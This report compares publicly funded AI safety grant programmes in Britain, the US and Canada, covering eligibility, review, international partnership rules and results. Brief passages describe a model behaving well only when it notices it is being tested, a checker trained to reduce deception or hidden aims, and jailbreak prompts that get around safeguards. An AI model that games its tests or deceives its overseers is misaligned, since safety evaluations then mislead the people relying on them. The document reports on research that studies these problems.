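# Collaboration across disciplines, sectors and countries in publicly funded AI safety research

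## How public money reaches AI safety research

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems could do, either by changing the systems or by preparing society for them. Companies that build AI and private foundations pay for some of it. Since 2023, public funders in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have also run grant competitions for it, mostly for universities and non-profits and in a few cases for companies. In Canada, an independent research organisation, rather than a ministry or state agency, distributes the government money. The funders set different rules for who could apply, who would choose among the applicants and what would happen to the results.

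### What the funders will pay for

AI safety research has no agreed boundary. Its best-known part is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute also includes human oversight and the avoidance of harmful side effects in alignment, and warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it distinguished model safety from systemic AI safety in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). Model safety means testing models for harmful capabilities and building technical fixes, while systemic AI safety means protecting societies and their infrastructure from what happens once people deploy the models. For example, a systemic project on fake images, as described in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5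 million research funding*, would intervene on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

The tightest definition is American. Under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and say how they would test it. NSF ruled out work that makes a system safer only as a by-product of making it more accurate. It also ruled out research on securing systems against attackers. Canada went the other way. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited work on law, public opinion, the history of nuclear and aviation regulation, and even the history of the idea of safety. ("Sociotechnical" research studies a technology together with the people and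 institutions around it.)

These differences make any comparison of national budgets for "AI safety" rough. A project on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, would have fallen outside NSF's scope in 2023. Two years later it would have suited the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. The institute's *Grants* page lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the problems for the fund to solve.

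### From Bletchley to the safety institutes

NSF posted its call for proposals in February 2023, eight months before governments held their first summit on AI safety, but the summits explain most of the public funding that came after.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, counted 28 countries there and highlighted their agreement to support scientific research into AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, saw the declaration as a sign of international consensus that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, carries significant risks. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, which a minister described to Parliament as a way to build the public sector's own capacity for safety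 testing and research. According to the Atlantic Council, within about six months the United States, Japan and Singapore had founded their own institutes, and the European Union had given its new AI Office a safety unit.

At the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) on 21 May 2024. The signatories commended the new institutes and announced an ambition to build an international network, but did not pledge any money. They acknowledged that policy needed a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". They wanted cooperation to rest on openness, but also listed research security, the protection of sensitive work from theft and misuse, among the practices they might promote.

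The next day, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, which funded the first grants to follow from the international agreement on cooperation. Donelan argued that the institute could now evaluate models and that the next job was to make AI safe across the whole of society. The grants went out through a national competition. Applicants had to be in the UK, although the government encouraged them to work with researchers in other countries.

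Canada opened its own institute in November 2024, and CIFAR (2024) announced that it would run part of the research with C$27 million of government money. Part of its case was that too little confidence in AI safety was keeping Canadian businesses from adopting AI. British ministers have since made a similar argument. Another argument for public funding is that some useful research will not happen without it. Applicants to the Challenge Fund must propose work that would not otherwise happen, which is hard to check because nobody can observe the same project without the grant. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports a related argument from OpenAI, a donor to a British-led fund, that outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans.

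In October 2026, Britain promised its institute a further £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is for the whole institute, which mainly tests models before release.

### The funders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies advanced AI systems itself and gives grants to outside researchers.

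UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is Britain's national research funding body. It includes the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which mainly funds businesses.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a separate British government agency that backs a few ambitious programmes, each under a programme director. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for tools that let AI agents produce software and control systems with mathematical proofs of safety. Ammann, the programme director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a statement of the programme's aims, that ARIA should run programmes that are unlikely to succeed without it.

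The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is part of the federal government. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the research programme in which investigators propose their own projects. A CIFAR council of researchers and representatives of public research bodies advises on the programme.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal agency for basic research, ran its safety programme with private partners, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures.

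### One grant from call to final report

The Systemic AI Safety Grants show the sequence well because AISI and UKRI set a date for nearly every step. The call opened on 15 October 2024, and AISI offered about twenty grants of up to £200,000 for twelve months of work. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* lists 5 February 2025 as the planned start date for the winners, about sixteen weeks after the call opened.

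Eligibility depended mainly on the applicant's employer, which had to be either an organisation that UKRI already recognised or one outside academia that could lawfully receive a British subsidy. Researchers without an employer could not apply. The AI Safety Institute also distinguished between roles within a project. The project lead, whom many funders call the principal investigator, is accountable to the funder for the grant. An international co-lead works for a research organisation abroad and helps design and run the project, but cannot take over if the lead steps down. A project partner normally contributes money or help in kind and receives little or nothing from the grant, while a subcontractor is paid for a defined piece of work.

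Applicants to this competition wrote a proposal straight away, with only an approximate budget. AISI's later competitions begin with an expression of interest, a short application that decides who may submit a full one. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, sets limits of 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and 200 for the budget. AISI then judges relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. In September 2025 it allowed one week for this review, which cut more than 800 applications to 101. The remaining applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them, before a panel independent of the sponsors assessed them.

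Peer review, the judging of proposals by other researchers, was quick in the systemic competition. Applications closed on 26 November, and UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* asked would-be reviewers to keep 28 November to 5 December free. More than 150 outsiders helped cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. The organisers had also reserved the option of partial randomisation, drawing lots among proposals that reviewers could not clearly rank.

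An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then compared the 82 against all the criteria. The panel could only make recommendations, and AISI made the final selection, taking its own objectives into account. Outside opinions are also advisory at NSF, where a program officer usually collects three to ten of them and makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months.

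Funders check an applicant's identity, finances and security risks, a process called due diligence, at different stages. Shortlisted applicants for the systemic grants had until 9 January 2025 to send the information for these checks, a detailed budget and an account of their partners. The British host organisation had to check any partners abroad. The Alignment Project runs its first checks earlier, before anyone reviews an expression of interest for quality.

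Alignment Project grantees have two weeks to sign a funding agreement and should begin work within two weeks of signing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays them monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. A small non-profit may find it harder than a university to cover a month of salaries while waiting for payment. AISI will consider paying in advance in exceptional cases.

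Reporting continues after the funding ends. Systemic grantees had to attend regular meetings and present work in progress. Alignment Project grantees must submit a final report, which AISI staff compare with the promised outcomes. NSF requires annual reports, a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, and a public summary, which it posts unedited.

The published timetables may not be reliable. For the Challenge Fund, AISI's own page gives two to four weeks for shortlisting and four weeks for the decision, but the listing on the government's grants site, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, allows twelve weeks for each.

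### Three kinds of collaboration

Cross-disciplinary research combines people or methods from different academic fields. Cross-sector research brings together universities, companies, non-profits or government bodies. International research involves people working in different countries. Funders often praise all three together, but a project can easily have one without the others.

British awards fund several kinds of collaboration. In a cross-sector project on systemic safety, King's College London is working with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics on workforce skills. In an international one, the University of Oxford is working with McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila on AI agents and the truthfulness of information. In the Alignment Project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control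 of AI systems. They bring a new discipline to the problem, though both work at American universities.

Funders collaborate as well as researchers, and the money that pays Bergemann and Morris crosses a border. The Alignment Project pools contributions from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia with those of companies and philanthropists. CIFAR supports four Canadian projects as part of it (CIFAR, 2026). A fund can have many kinds of contributors while each of its grants goes to a single university department, so evidence on the performance of mixed research teams does not apply to mixed groups of funders.

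### The programmes and what divides them

The table lists six programmes by starting year. techUK's *UK Launches £200,000 Grants for Systemic AI Safety* (2024) puts the first phase of the systemic grants at £4 million of the £8.5 million total. The UK government gave the Challenge Fund £5 million. The Canadian figure is the sum for eight projects reported in Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026), a small part of CIFAR's C$27 million.

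| Programme | Year | Budget | Who may lead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF | 2023 | $20m | US universities and non-profit research bodies | NSF |
| Safeguarded AI, ARIA | 2024 | £59m | Teams from universities, companies or non-profits | ARIA, through a programme director |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, AI Safety Institute with UKRI | 2024 | £8.5m | UK-based organisations | AISI, on a panel's advice |
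| Challenge Fund, AI Security Institute | 2025 | £5m | Universities and non-profits, in the UK or abroad | AISI |
| Alignment Project, AI Security Institute and partners | 2025 | £15m at launch, £27m by February 2026 | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | AISI and its partners, after expert review |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects, CIFAR | 2025 | Over C$1m | Social science or humanities scholars at Canadian universities | CIFAR, on the advice of its council and outside experts |

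Funders disagree most visibly about who may lead a project. The rules vary even within AISI, which limited one competition to British organisations and opened the next two to applicants worldwide. Funders also differ on whether to require a mix of fields. CIFAR's 2025 call reserved the lead role for researchers in particular disciplines, whereas AISI only encourages interdisciplinary teams.

Public programmes that take private money differ in how much say they give private funders over which projects are funded. NSF let its private partners observe the review but made the decisions itself. In the Alignment Project, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, although OpenAI has said that its contribution does not influence the selection. A funder can base its choice of projects largely on the advice of outside reviewers or, as ARIA does, leave it to a programme director with a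 view of where the field should go.

Recipients of the systemic grants keep their intellectual property but have to make reasonable efforts to publish what they learn, and to release any software under an open-source licence. These terms suit a study of how hospitals adopt AI better than a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards, whose results an attacker could use as readily as a defender.

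## The case for a worldwide competition: the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund

Through the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, a British government department was willing to fund research teams abroad, for example in California or Tübingen, and it needed a reason to do so.

When the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, argued that international coordination was necessary. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Irving called alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced" challenges of the time and said progress was too slow for the pace at which companies were building AI. The argument assumes, without saying so, that a method for keeping AI systems under control protects people in Britain wherever it is discovered.

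"Under-resourced" was a fair description of research outside the AI companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The British fund started with £15 million, or about $20 million, which was more than Open Philanthropy had spent in that year. Neither figure includes what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

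A funder that does not know where a solution will come from also has good reason to search widely. The UK AI Security Institute argues that no single discipline will solve alignment, and names cognitive science, information theory and learning theory (the mathematics of how systems learn from data) as fields that could contribute. In its guidance for applicants, it therefore welcomed people who were only beginning to explore alignment, and expected to need researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before".

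Outsiders may not know what others have already tried, or may solve an elegant problem that has little to do with real AI systems. Much of the Alignment Project's procedure seems designed to get the benefit of new people while avoiding these mistakes.

### A smaller fund for known problems

The Challenge Fund came first, in March 2025, and had a more modest purpose. It offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so its £5 million could cover 25 to 100 projects. Unlike the Alignment Project, it was closed to companies.

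The AI Security Institute (AISI) already had a list of questions for the Challenge Fund. It was particularly interested in cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI, and failures in systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, though it accepted other topics. It hoped to bring academic researchers closer to its own staff, and suggested that the results might feed into its testing of real models. A notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), described the intended recipients as leading AI experts around the world. The worldwide call was meant to find the best specialists for AISI's questions, whereas the Alignment Project was also meant to attract people who were not yet specialists.

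The Challenge Fund also accepted applications on a rolling basis. AISI timed each stage from the day an application arrived, so it could fund urgent work without waiting for a common deadline. But it had to commit money before it had seen all the applications. For the Alignment Project, AISI returned to a single deadline and encouraged applicants whom the Challenge Fund had rejected to apply.

### Who could apply to the Alignment Project

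The competition was open to "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Applicants could be of any nationality. A university qualified if its country's main research agency would fund it, and a non-profit qualified if it was registered as one in its home country.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained the rules for applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers to their questions. The project lead needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period, so most PhD students could join a project but not lead one. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation that could hold the money, which the systemic grants had not offered. AISI accepted teams of one or two people as well as consortia.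 A university could submit any number of different proposals.

Companies could enter the same competition as universities, but only some of the fund's backers would consider them. Those backers might offer venture capital in exchange for a share of the company, instead of the grant a university would receive. Under British subsidy law, a business might also be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in small subsidies over three financial years.

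The competition invited people new to alignment, but some of its rules in practice excluded people new to research. AISI would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills they needed already. It also warned people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. An economist who wanted to learn how companies train language models could not charge a course to the grant, and would have done better to find a collaborator who already knew.

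### How AISI chose

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. The main part was a 500-word statement on what problem they wanted to solve, why it mattered, how they would approach it and what was new. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. At this stage they needed only a rough budget and did not need their university's formal approval. Applying therefore took little effort, which matters most to people who are unsure whether they belong in the field.

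Two of AISI's five criteria directly affected newcomers. One was innovation, which meant going beyond a small improvement on existing work. As part of this criterion, AISI encouraged collaboration across disciplines or sectors "where applicable", so a proposal from a single department could still do well. The other was the ability to deliver, which applicants had to show through expertise, a track record and a sensible budget.

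The UK AI Security Institute said a successful application had to pass all five. When asked which counted most, it said it would judge expressions of interest as a whole, and that those showing relevance, feasibility and practical impact were most likely to succeed. Requiring applications to pass all five was cautious for a fund that wanted to widen the range of approaches. If AISI applied that rule strictly, a brilliant idea from an unfamiliar field could not make up for a thin track record or an uncertain plan.

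The research sponsors did the first review of quality and also spent weeks helping shortlisted applicants to narrow their questions, improve their methods, look for risks and match their budgets to the work. The independent panel then made recommendations to a selection board. Sponsors could not sit on the panel because AISI wanted "to avoid advocacy bias", the natural wish to see a proposal succeed after weeks of working on it. After the award, sponsors typically held monthly calls with the grantee.

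A sponsor's advice was probably the most useful thing the competition offered to someone from outside the field. A mathematician with a promising theorem could learn from a sponsor which assumptions fail in real systems before a panel could reject the proposal for making them. Sponsors also had a great deal of influence, because they helped decide who reached the shortlist and then shaped what those people proposed. Only the final judgement was independent of them, so proposals from very different places may have looked more alike by the time they reached the panel.

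### Eight hundred applications and sixty grants

AISI funded 60 of the applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The previous year's systemic competition had a similar overall success rate but reached it differently.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 (at most 13%) | 82 (at most 27%) |
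| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | At most 7.5% | At most 6.7% |

About 94% of the Alignment Project's rejections came at the first stage, and applicants who passed it had a better than even chance of being funded. If AISI kept to its plan of completing that stage in one week, reviewers assessed about 160 applications each working day, and close to a million words if applicants used their full allowance. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so a newcomer could not tell whether the problem was the idea or only its presentation.

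A short first stage saves a lot of work. If all 800 applications had been full proposals, more than 700 teams would have written detailed budgets without winning funding. But it also means reviewers make the most important decision when they have the least time and information, and the merit of an unfamiliar idea is harder to recognise in 500 words than that of a familiar one.

The later stages appear to have taken longer than AISI had planned. It had promised decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025 and wanted projects to start soon afterwards, but it did not announce the awards until February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* tied the announcement to the end of the AI Impact Summit in India, where ministers also presented new donors, and this may partly explain the delay. At least one winner knew earlier, since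 a German institute published news of its award on 10 February.

### What the money is for

Bergemann and Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, are the best example of researchers from a discipline new to AI safety. Their field, mechanism design, studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result, as in a well-run auction. The related field of information design studies who should know what. According to the AI Security Institute, the economists will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. Their second line of work concerns memory. Engineers can build an AI system to remember some things and forget others, which employers cannot do with staff. This may offer a way to control behaviour that economists studying human institutions have never had to consider.

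LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system keeps track of where web data came from and how far to trust it, so the model can separate fact from opinion. Another part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. These two components communicate in ordinary language, which should make the reasoning easier for people to inspect. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

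Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says the advisers guide the direction of the fund, and it committed to considering conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Still, when a fund that is looking for new people gives a grant to an organisation founded by one of its advisers, it would help if the fund published how it handled the conflict.

The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, is studying test awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Safety tests can't show whether a model is safe if it behaves well only when it is tested. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping plan to develop ways to measure and reduce this ability, and to release the results openly. The institute names AISI's parent department as its funder. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, much longer than the four to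 six months AISI had recommended for projects it funded directly.

Stanford has at least three of the grants. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an alternative to the usual optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce good models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new method follows a known probability distribution, and the team is investigating whether this lets them steer training towards better-aligned solutions. The university's department of management science and engineering describes the other two grants in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system. John Duchi, a statistician and electrical engineer, leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what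 data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

These six projects are too few and too well publicised to represent all sixty, but they do suggest what "many fields" means here. AISI's summary of the awards mentions mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and OpenAI's description of the portfolio adds game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. Apart from cognitive science, all of these fields rely largely on mathematical models. AISI had said it would accept non-technical proposals on governance or international relations if they fitted its priorities. But the fund's two main questions were how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them, and neither offers much opportunity for lawyers or historians to contribute.

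It is also unclear how many grantees are new to the subject. The economists seem to be, but LawZero exists to build safe AI, and Andriushchenko already runs a research group on AI safety and alignment. Funding people already in the field is a sensible use of public money, but it is weak evidence that a worldwide call brings in researchers who had never thought about alignment.

### From 42 countries to eight

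The sixty projects come from eight countries. The government did not name them, but they include the United States, Germany and Canada. Applicants from thirty-four other countries, four in every five that applied, received nothing.

With so few grants, some of the countries that applied were bound to get none. As a rough calculation, suppose every application had the same 7.5% chance. If each of the 42 countries had sent about 19 applications, grants would have gone to around 32 of them. The real numbers were surely less even. If the second country had sent half as many applications as the first, the third a third as many, and so on, grants would still have gone to about 23. For grants to go to only eight countries by luck alone, nearly all the applications would have had to come from a handful of countries. Either that happened, or applicants from some countries did much better than applicants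 from others.

Even if the second explanation is right, the reviewers may have been fair. Researchers in countries with large AI departments may have had better ideas or longer track records. They may also have had more practice at writing proposals in English and a research office that knew what British officials wanted. Application counts and success rates by country would help narrow this down, but they could not separate the quality of an idea from the experience of the person presenting it.

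Grants were similarly concentrated among institutions. Sixty grants among 466 institutions is about one grant for every eight institutions, but Stanford has at least three. Entries were not limited, so a large university could submit many proposals and win several grants at the ordinary success rate. The advisers also brought little geographical variety. Of the seven the government listed, five work at North American universities, and the other two are at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind.

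AISI wanted the best ideas wherever they were, though, and never promised to spread the money around the world. The competition served that aim in a way a national one could not have, by funding teams at Yale, MIT, Stanford and Tübingen, none of which could have led a project under the rules of the systemic grants. It is less clear whether those teams needed British money. The Challenge Fund required that the research would not otherwise happen. The Alignment Project asked applicants to explain why they needed the funding, but this was not one of its five criteria, and several of the known winners work at universities with many other sources of support.

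The worldwide call greatly enlarged the pool from which AISI could choose and brought in some strong teams that it could not reach before. But it did not lead to a worldwide portfolio, and a funder that wants one will have to do more than accept applications from any country. The funder could, for instance, help applicants in countries with little experience of the field before the first review, instead of only after they are shortlisted.

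### The second round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August, however, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes.

It gave no reason, but money may be part of the explanation. When the awards were announced, AISI and the government described £27 million as the funding available. AISI later wrote that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. If so, the average award was worth up to £450,000 and little or nothing remained for a second round. Otherwise, some of the money was still unspent in February.

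Staff were also leaving AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), published in May, Irving announced a move back to California for family reasons and a plan to remain an adviser to the institute. A month later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the fund's backers, reported in *Import AI 461* (2026) that Irving and other researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined the research group Timaeus to start a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. The team that had run the worldwide competition was losing its leader and several members just when the next round should have opened. AISI has not linked the departures to the missed opening.

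The new organisation, Resolution, is based on a different idea of how research advances. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in one office in Berkeley. Its founders argue that science moves fastest when talented people from different parts of a field talk all the time, preferably in the same building. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and AI systems far more capable than people arrive within a few years, the groups will have time for very few exchanges. The founders also expect AI companies to share their most advanced unreleased models only with groups that have invested heavily in security. A large organisation can spread that cost over many projects, unlike a two-person team with a £100,000 grant.

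This is a serious objection to handing out sixty separate grants, but the evidence for it is thin. The founders draw mainly on their own experience of AISI and Timaeus working together, and they were recruiting staff and raising money when they made the case. They also leave room for variety. They plan to give research directors a good deal of independence, want universities and small groups to continue, and may one day make grants themselves. Irving had argued in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams inside AI companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and that independent groups could supply the missing ones. Both arguments can be right, because a worldwide competition is a good way to find an auction theorist with something to say about AI memory but does little to get that theorist into regular conversation with the people who train the models.

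Private funding has since become heavily concentrated. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a single grant, nearly five times the size of the whole Alignment Project, from the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Resolution does not plan to recruit early-career people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that competing for experienced researchers may leave these people with fewer opportunities.

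## The case for keeping the lead at home: the Systemic AI Safety Grants and rules on foreign partners

Before AISI opened its competitions to applicants worldwide, it ran the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which funded only projects led by organisations in Britain. Researchers abroad could help direct a project and receive part of the money, but the British organisation held the grant and was responsible for it.

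### Why a government might want a domestic lead

A funder has to account for public money, and this is easier when the recipient is in its own country. UKRI, which ran the competition with AISI, pays the grant to the British organisation, which then pays its partners abroad. British universities use a common method to calculate overheads, such as buildings and administration. Institutions abroad do not use it, so UKRI cannot check their figures and, under its policy on international co-leads, normally refuses to pay their overheads.

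The Systemic AI Safety Grants had strict terms. According to the AI Safety Institute, grantees had to report on spending and progress every quarter, and to tell their project officer at once if spending differed from the year's plan by more than 5%. They had to cover any overspend themselves and could get extra time only in exceptional circumstances. UKRI can enforce terms like these much more easily on a British university, which will want more grants from it, than on a laboratory abroad that may never apply again.

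But a funder can get that hold in other ways, such as by paying in arrears. AISI pays Alignment Project grantees this way, so it can withhold the next payment from a team in California as easily as from one in Leeds.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also wanted the grants to benefit Britain, which was funding them. It expected them to produce more AI safety research and help the country take a leading role in the field. When it opened the competition, it linked the programme to economic growth and public confidence in AI as well.

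This argument is stronger for systemic safety than for alignment. A method for training a more honest model should work equally well in any country, but how a hospital or a court comes to depend on AI varies with national law, how the institution is run and which regulator can step in. Studying this requires access to the institutions. AISI also hoped that governments would take up the results quickly, which is more likely when the researchers and officials already meet.

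Some of the projects it funded fit this description well. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries, and Ulster University is studying its use in judicial decisions. Others have little to do with British institutions. A team at Oxford is testing the safety of AI agents that operate computers, and another at Edinburgh is studying how agents compete and cooperate in games. Their results should be as useful in Canada as in Britain, and a researcher in Canada could have led either project.

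Research security gives a government another reason to keep the lead at home. A study of a telecom network or a dangerous industrial site may uncover weaknesses that a partner abroad could pass on. With a British lead, one organisation under British law is responsible for protecting the work, and UKRI could suspend a systemic grant if that organisation was careless.

### What partners could do

An international co-lead had to make "a major intellectual contribution to the design and conduct of the project", and the application had to explain what the co-lead would add. Because the co-lead could never take over as lead, a project that lost its lead had to find a new one in Britain, even if the co-lead knew the work best.

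At most 30% of the cost, or £60,000 of the maximum £200,000, could go abroad. For a year's work, that might pay for one early-career researcher and some travel. Under UKRI's current policy, last updated in January 2026, the money can pay for research staff, travel and consumables, but normally not for any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000. It can pay a co-lead's salary only if the applicants justify it, for instance by showing that grants normally pay such salaries at the institution abroad and that no other source will.

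On an ordinary UKRI grant, a foreign partner's share of UKRI's money can slightly exceed the cap, because the cap applies to the full cost of the project. According to UKRI's *Review of the International Co-Investigator Policy* (2023), UKRI pays a foreign co-lead's costs in full but usually only 80% of a British university's. If a project costs £100,000, of which £30,000 is abroad, UKRI pays the £30,000 and 80% of the other £70,000, which is £56,000. The foreign partner gets about 35% of UKRI's £86,000, and the British university has to cover the remaining £14,000 of the project's cost.

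British companies and civil society groups had more options. They could lead a project or share the lead, join as project partners and claim minor costs such as travel, or work as subcontractors if the host organisation followed its own purchasing rules.

Companies abroad, such as American AI companies, could help a British project but could expect to be paid little more than their travel costs. An international co-lead had to work for a research organisation, and AISI described subcontractors as coming "from anywhere in the UK".

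It was also hard for a project to be both international and led by a company. AISI required any team with an international co-lead to have a British lead eligible for money from EPSRC, which mainly funds universities. UKRI's policy on international co-leads does not cover Innovate UK, its arm for businesses. Similarly, in social science grants, UKRI's *Project co-lead international policy guidance* sets a single 30% allowance for co-leads from richer countries and those from British businesses, charities and government bodies, so spending more on a British company leaves less for a university in a country such as Canada.

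### The twenty awards

AISI chose 20 projects from over 300 applications, looking for innovative and practical work on problems that advanced AI could cause for society within two to five years.

AISI also hoped to find groups that it knew little about or had underestimated. Its published list of awards suggests that it partly succeeded. The list includes Coventry, Ulster and Anglia Ruskin universities, as well as Newtons Tree, which has a project on AI in clinical care. But six of the twenty projects involve Oxford or Edinburgh, three each. AISI let each person lead only one application but set no limit for institutions.

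Thirteen of the projects list a single organisation. Of the other seven, three link British universities with each other, two bring in companies and two include organisations abroad. One of the international projects is Oxford's with McGill and Mila. In the other, Southampton and University College London are working with Queensland University of Technology in Australia on AI models that can identify where a photograph was taken. Newtons Tree has a grant of its own, which brings the number of projects that appear to involve companies to three. No project lists both a company and an organisation abroad.

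Two international projects out of twenty is not good evidence that the rules put people off. UKRI's review found international co-leads on 16% of awards from its councils for medicine, social science, and the arts and humanities, which used the same cap. If each systemic project had a 16% chance of including one, two or fewer of the twenty would have one about 36% of the time. The list may also understate collaboration, since it gives only the project leads and their organisations, and unpaid partners and subcontractors would not normally appear.

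In its first notice of the programme, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute (AISI) promised to invite bids for more substantial projects. It later said it would judge the first phase partly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in a second phase.

There is no sign that the second phase has happened. At the end of May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed no further systemic competition and still described the twenty projects as under way. The grants should have ended by February 2026, so either they began late or the page was out of date. The Straits Times's October 2026 report on the institute's extra £120 million did not mention a second phase either.

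The first phase left more than half of the £8.5 million unspent. Some of it may have gone into the £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened a few months later, but AISI's grants page does not mention a connection. Without a later phase, the argument about national benefit is weaker, because building a research community takes longer than a year.

### Exclude, cap, permit or require

Britain's cap is a compromise between excluding foreign organisations and treating them like domestic ones. A funder can also go beyond equal treatment by requiring applicants to have partners abroad. The table gives the Dutch and Swiss rules, which apply to research in general, as UKRI's review described them in 2023.

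| Rule | Example | Position of organisations abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Cannot apply for a grant |
| Exclude | Horizon Europe, for Chinese organisations in digital research | Cannot take part, even unpaid |
| Cap | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to 30% of the cost, under a British lead |
| Cap | Dutch Research Council | Up to 50% of the budget, normally only for expertise that the Netherlands lacks |
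| Cap | Swiss National Science Foundation | Up to 20%, with at least two Swiss applicants |
| Permit | Challenge Fund and Alignment Project | Can lead and can receive the whole grant |
| Require | Horizon Europe, in general | At least three organisations in three countries |

ARIA's rule is close to a cap on work abroad, since the agency normally wants most of the work to happen in Britain. The Dutch condition is stricter than the British one in one respect, because applicants have to show that nobody in the Netherlands could do what the foreign partner would do, and not just that the partner would add something.

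Some funders relax their caps for partners in certain countries. Under an agreement from November 2022, a British co-lead can receive up to half of a Norwegian research council grant, although a Norwegian co-lead can receive only the usual 30% of a British grant. UKRI can also raise or lift its cap for partners in poorer countries. This exception excludes India and China, although both are on the international list of countries that qualify for aid. AISI's rules for the systemic grants applied the same 30% cap to all foreign partners.

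The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, requires some foreign partners and excludes others. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes* requires an ordinary research project to include at least three independent organisations, each in a different country. One must be in an EU member state, and the others can be in member states or in associated countries, which have joined the programme by agreement. Britain and Canada are both associated, so a university in each could apply together with one in France, but no two of them could apply without the third.

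This rule makes sense for a budget that many countries pay into, because it stops any one country from taking a grant alone. The risk is that a team of two adds a third partner only to qualify. Organisations in other countries, such as the United States, can usually join but do not normally receive EU money.

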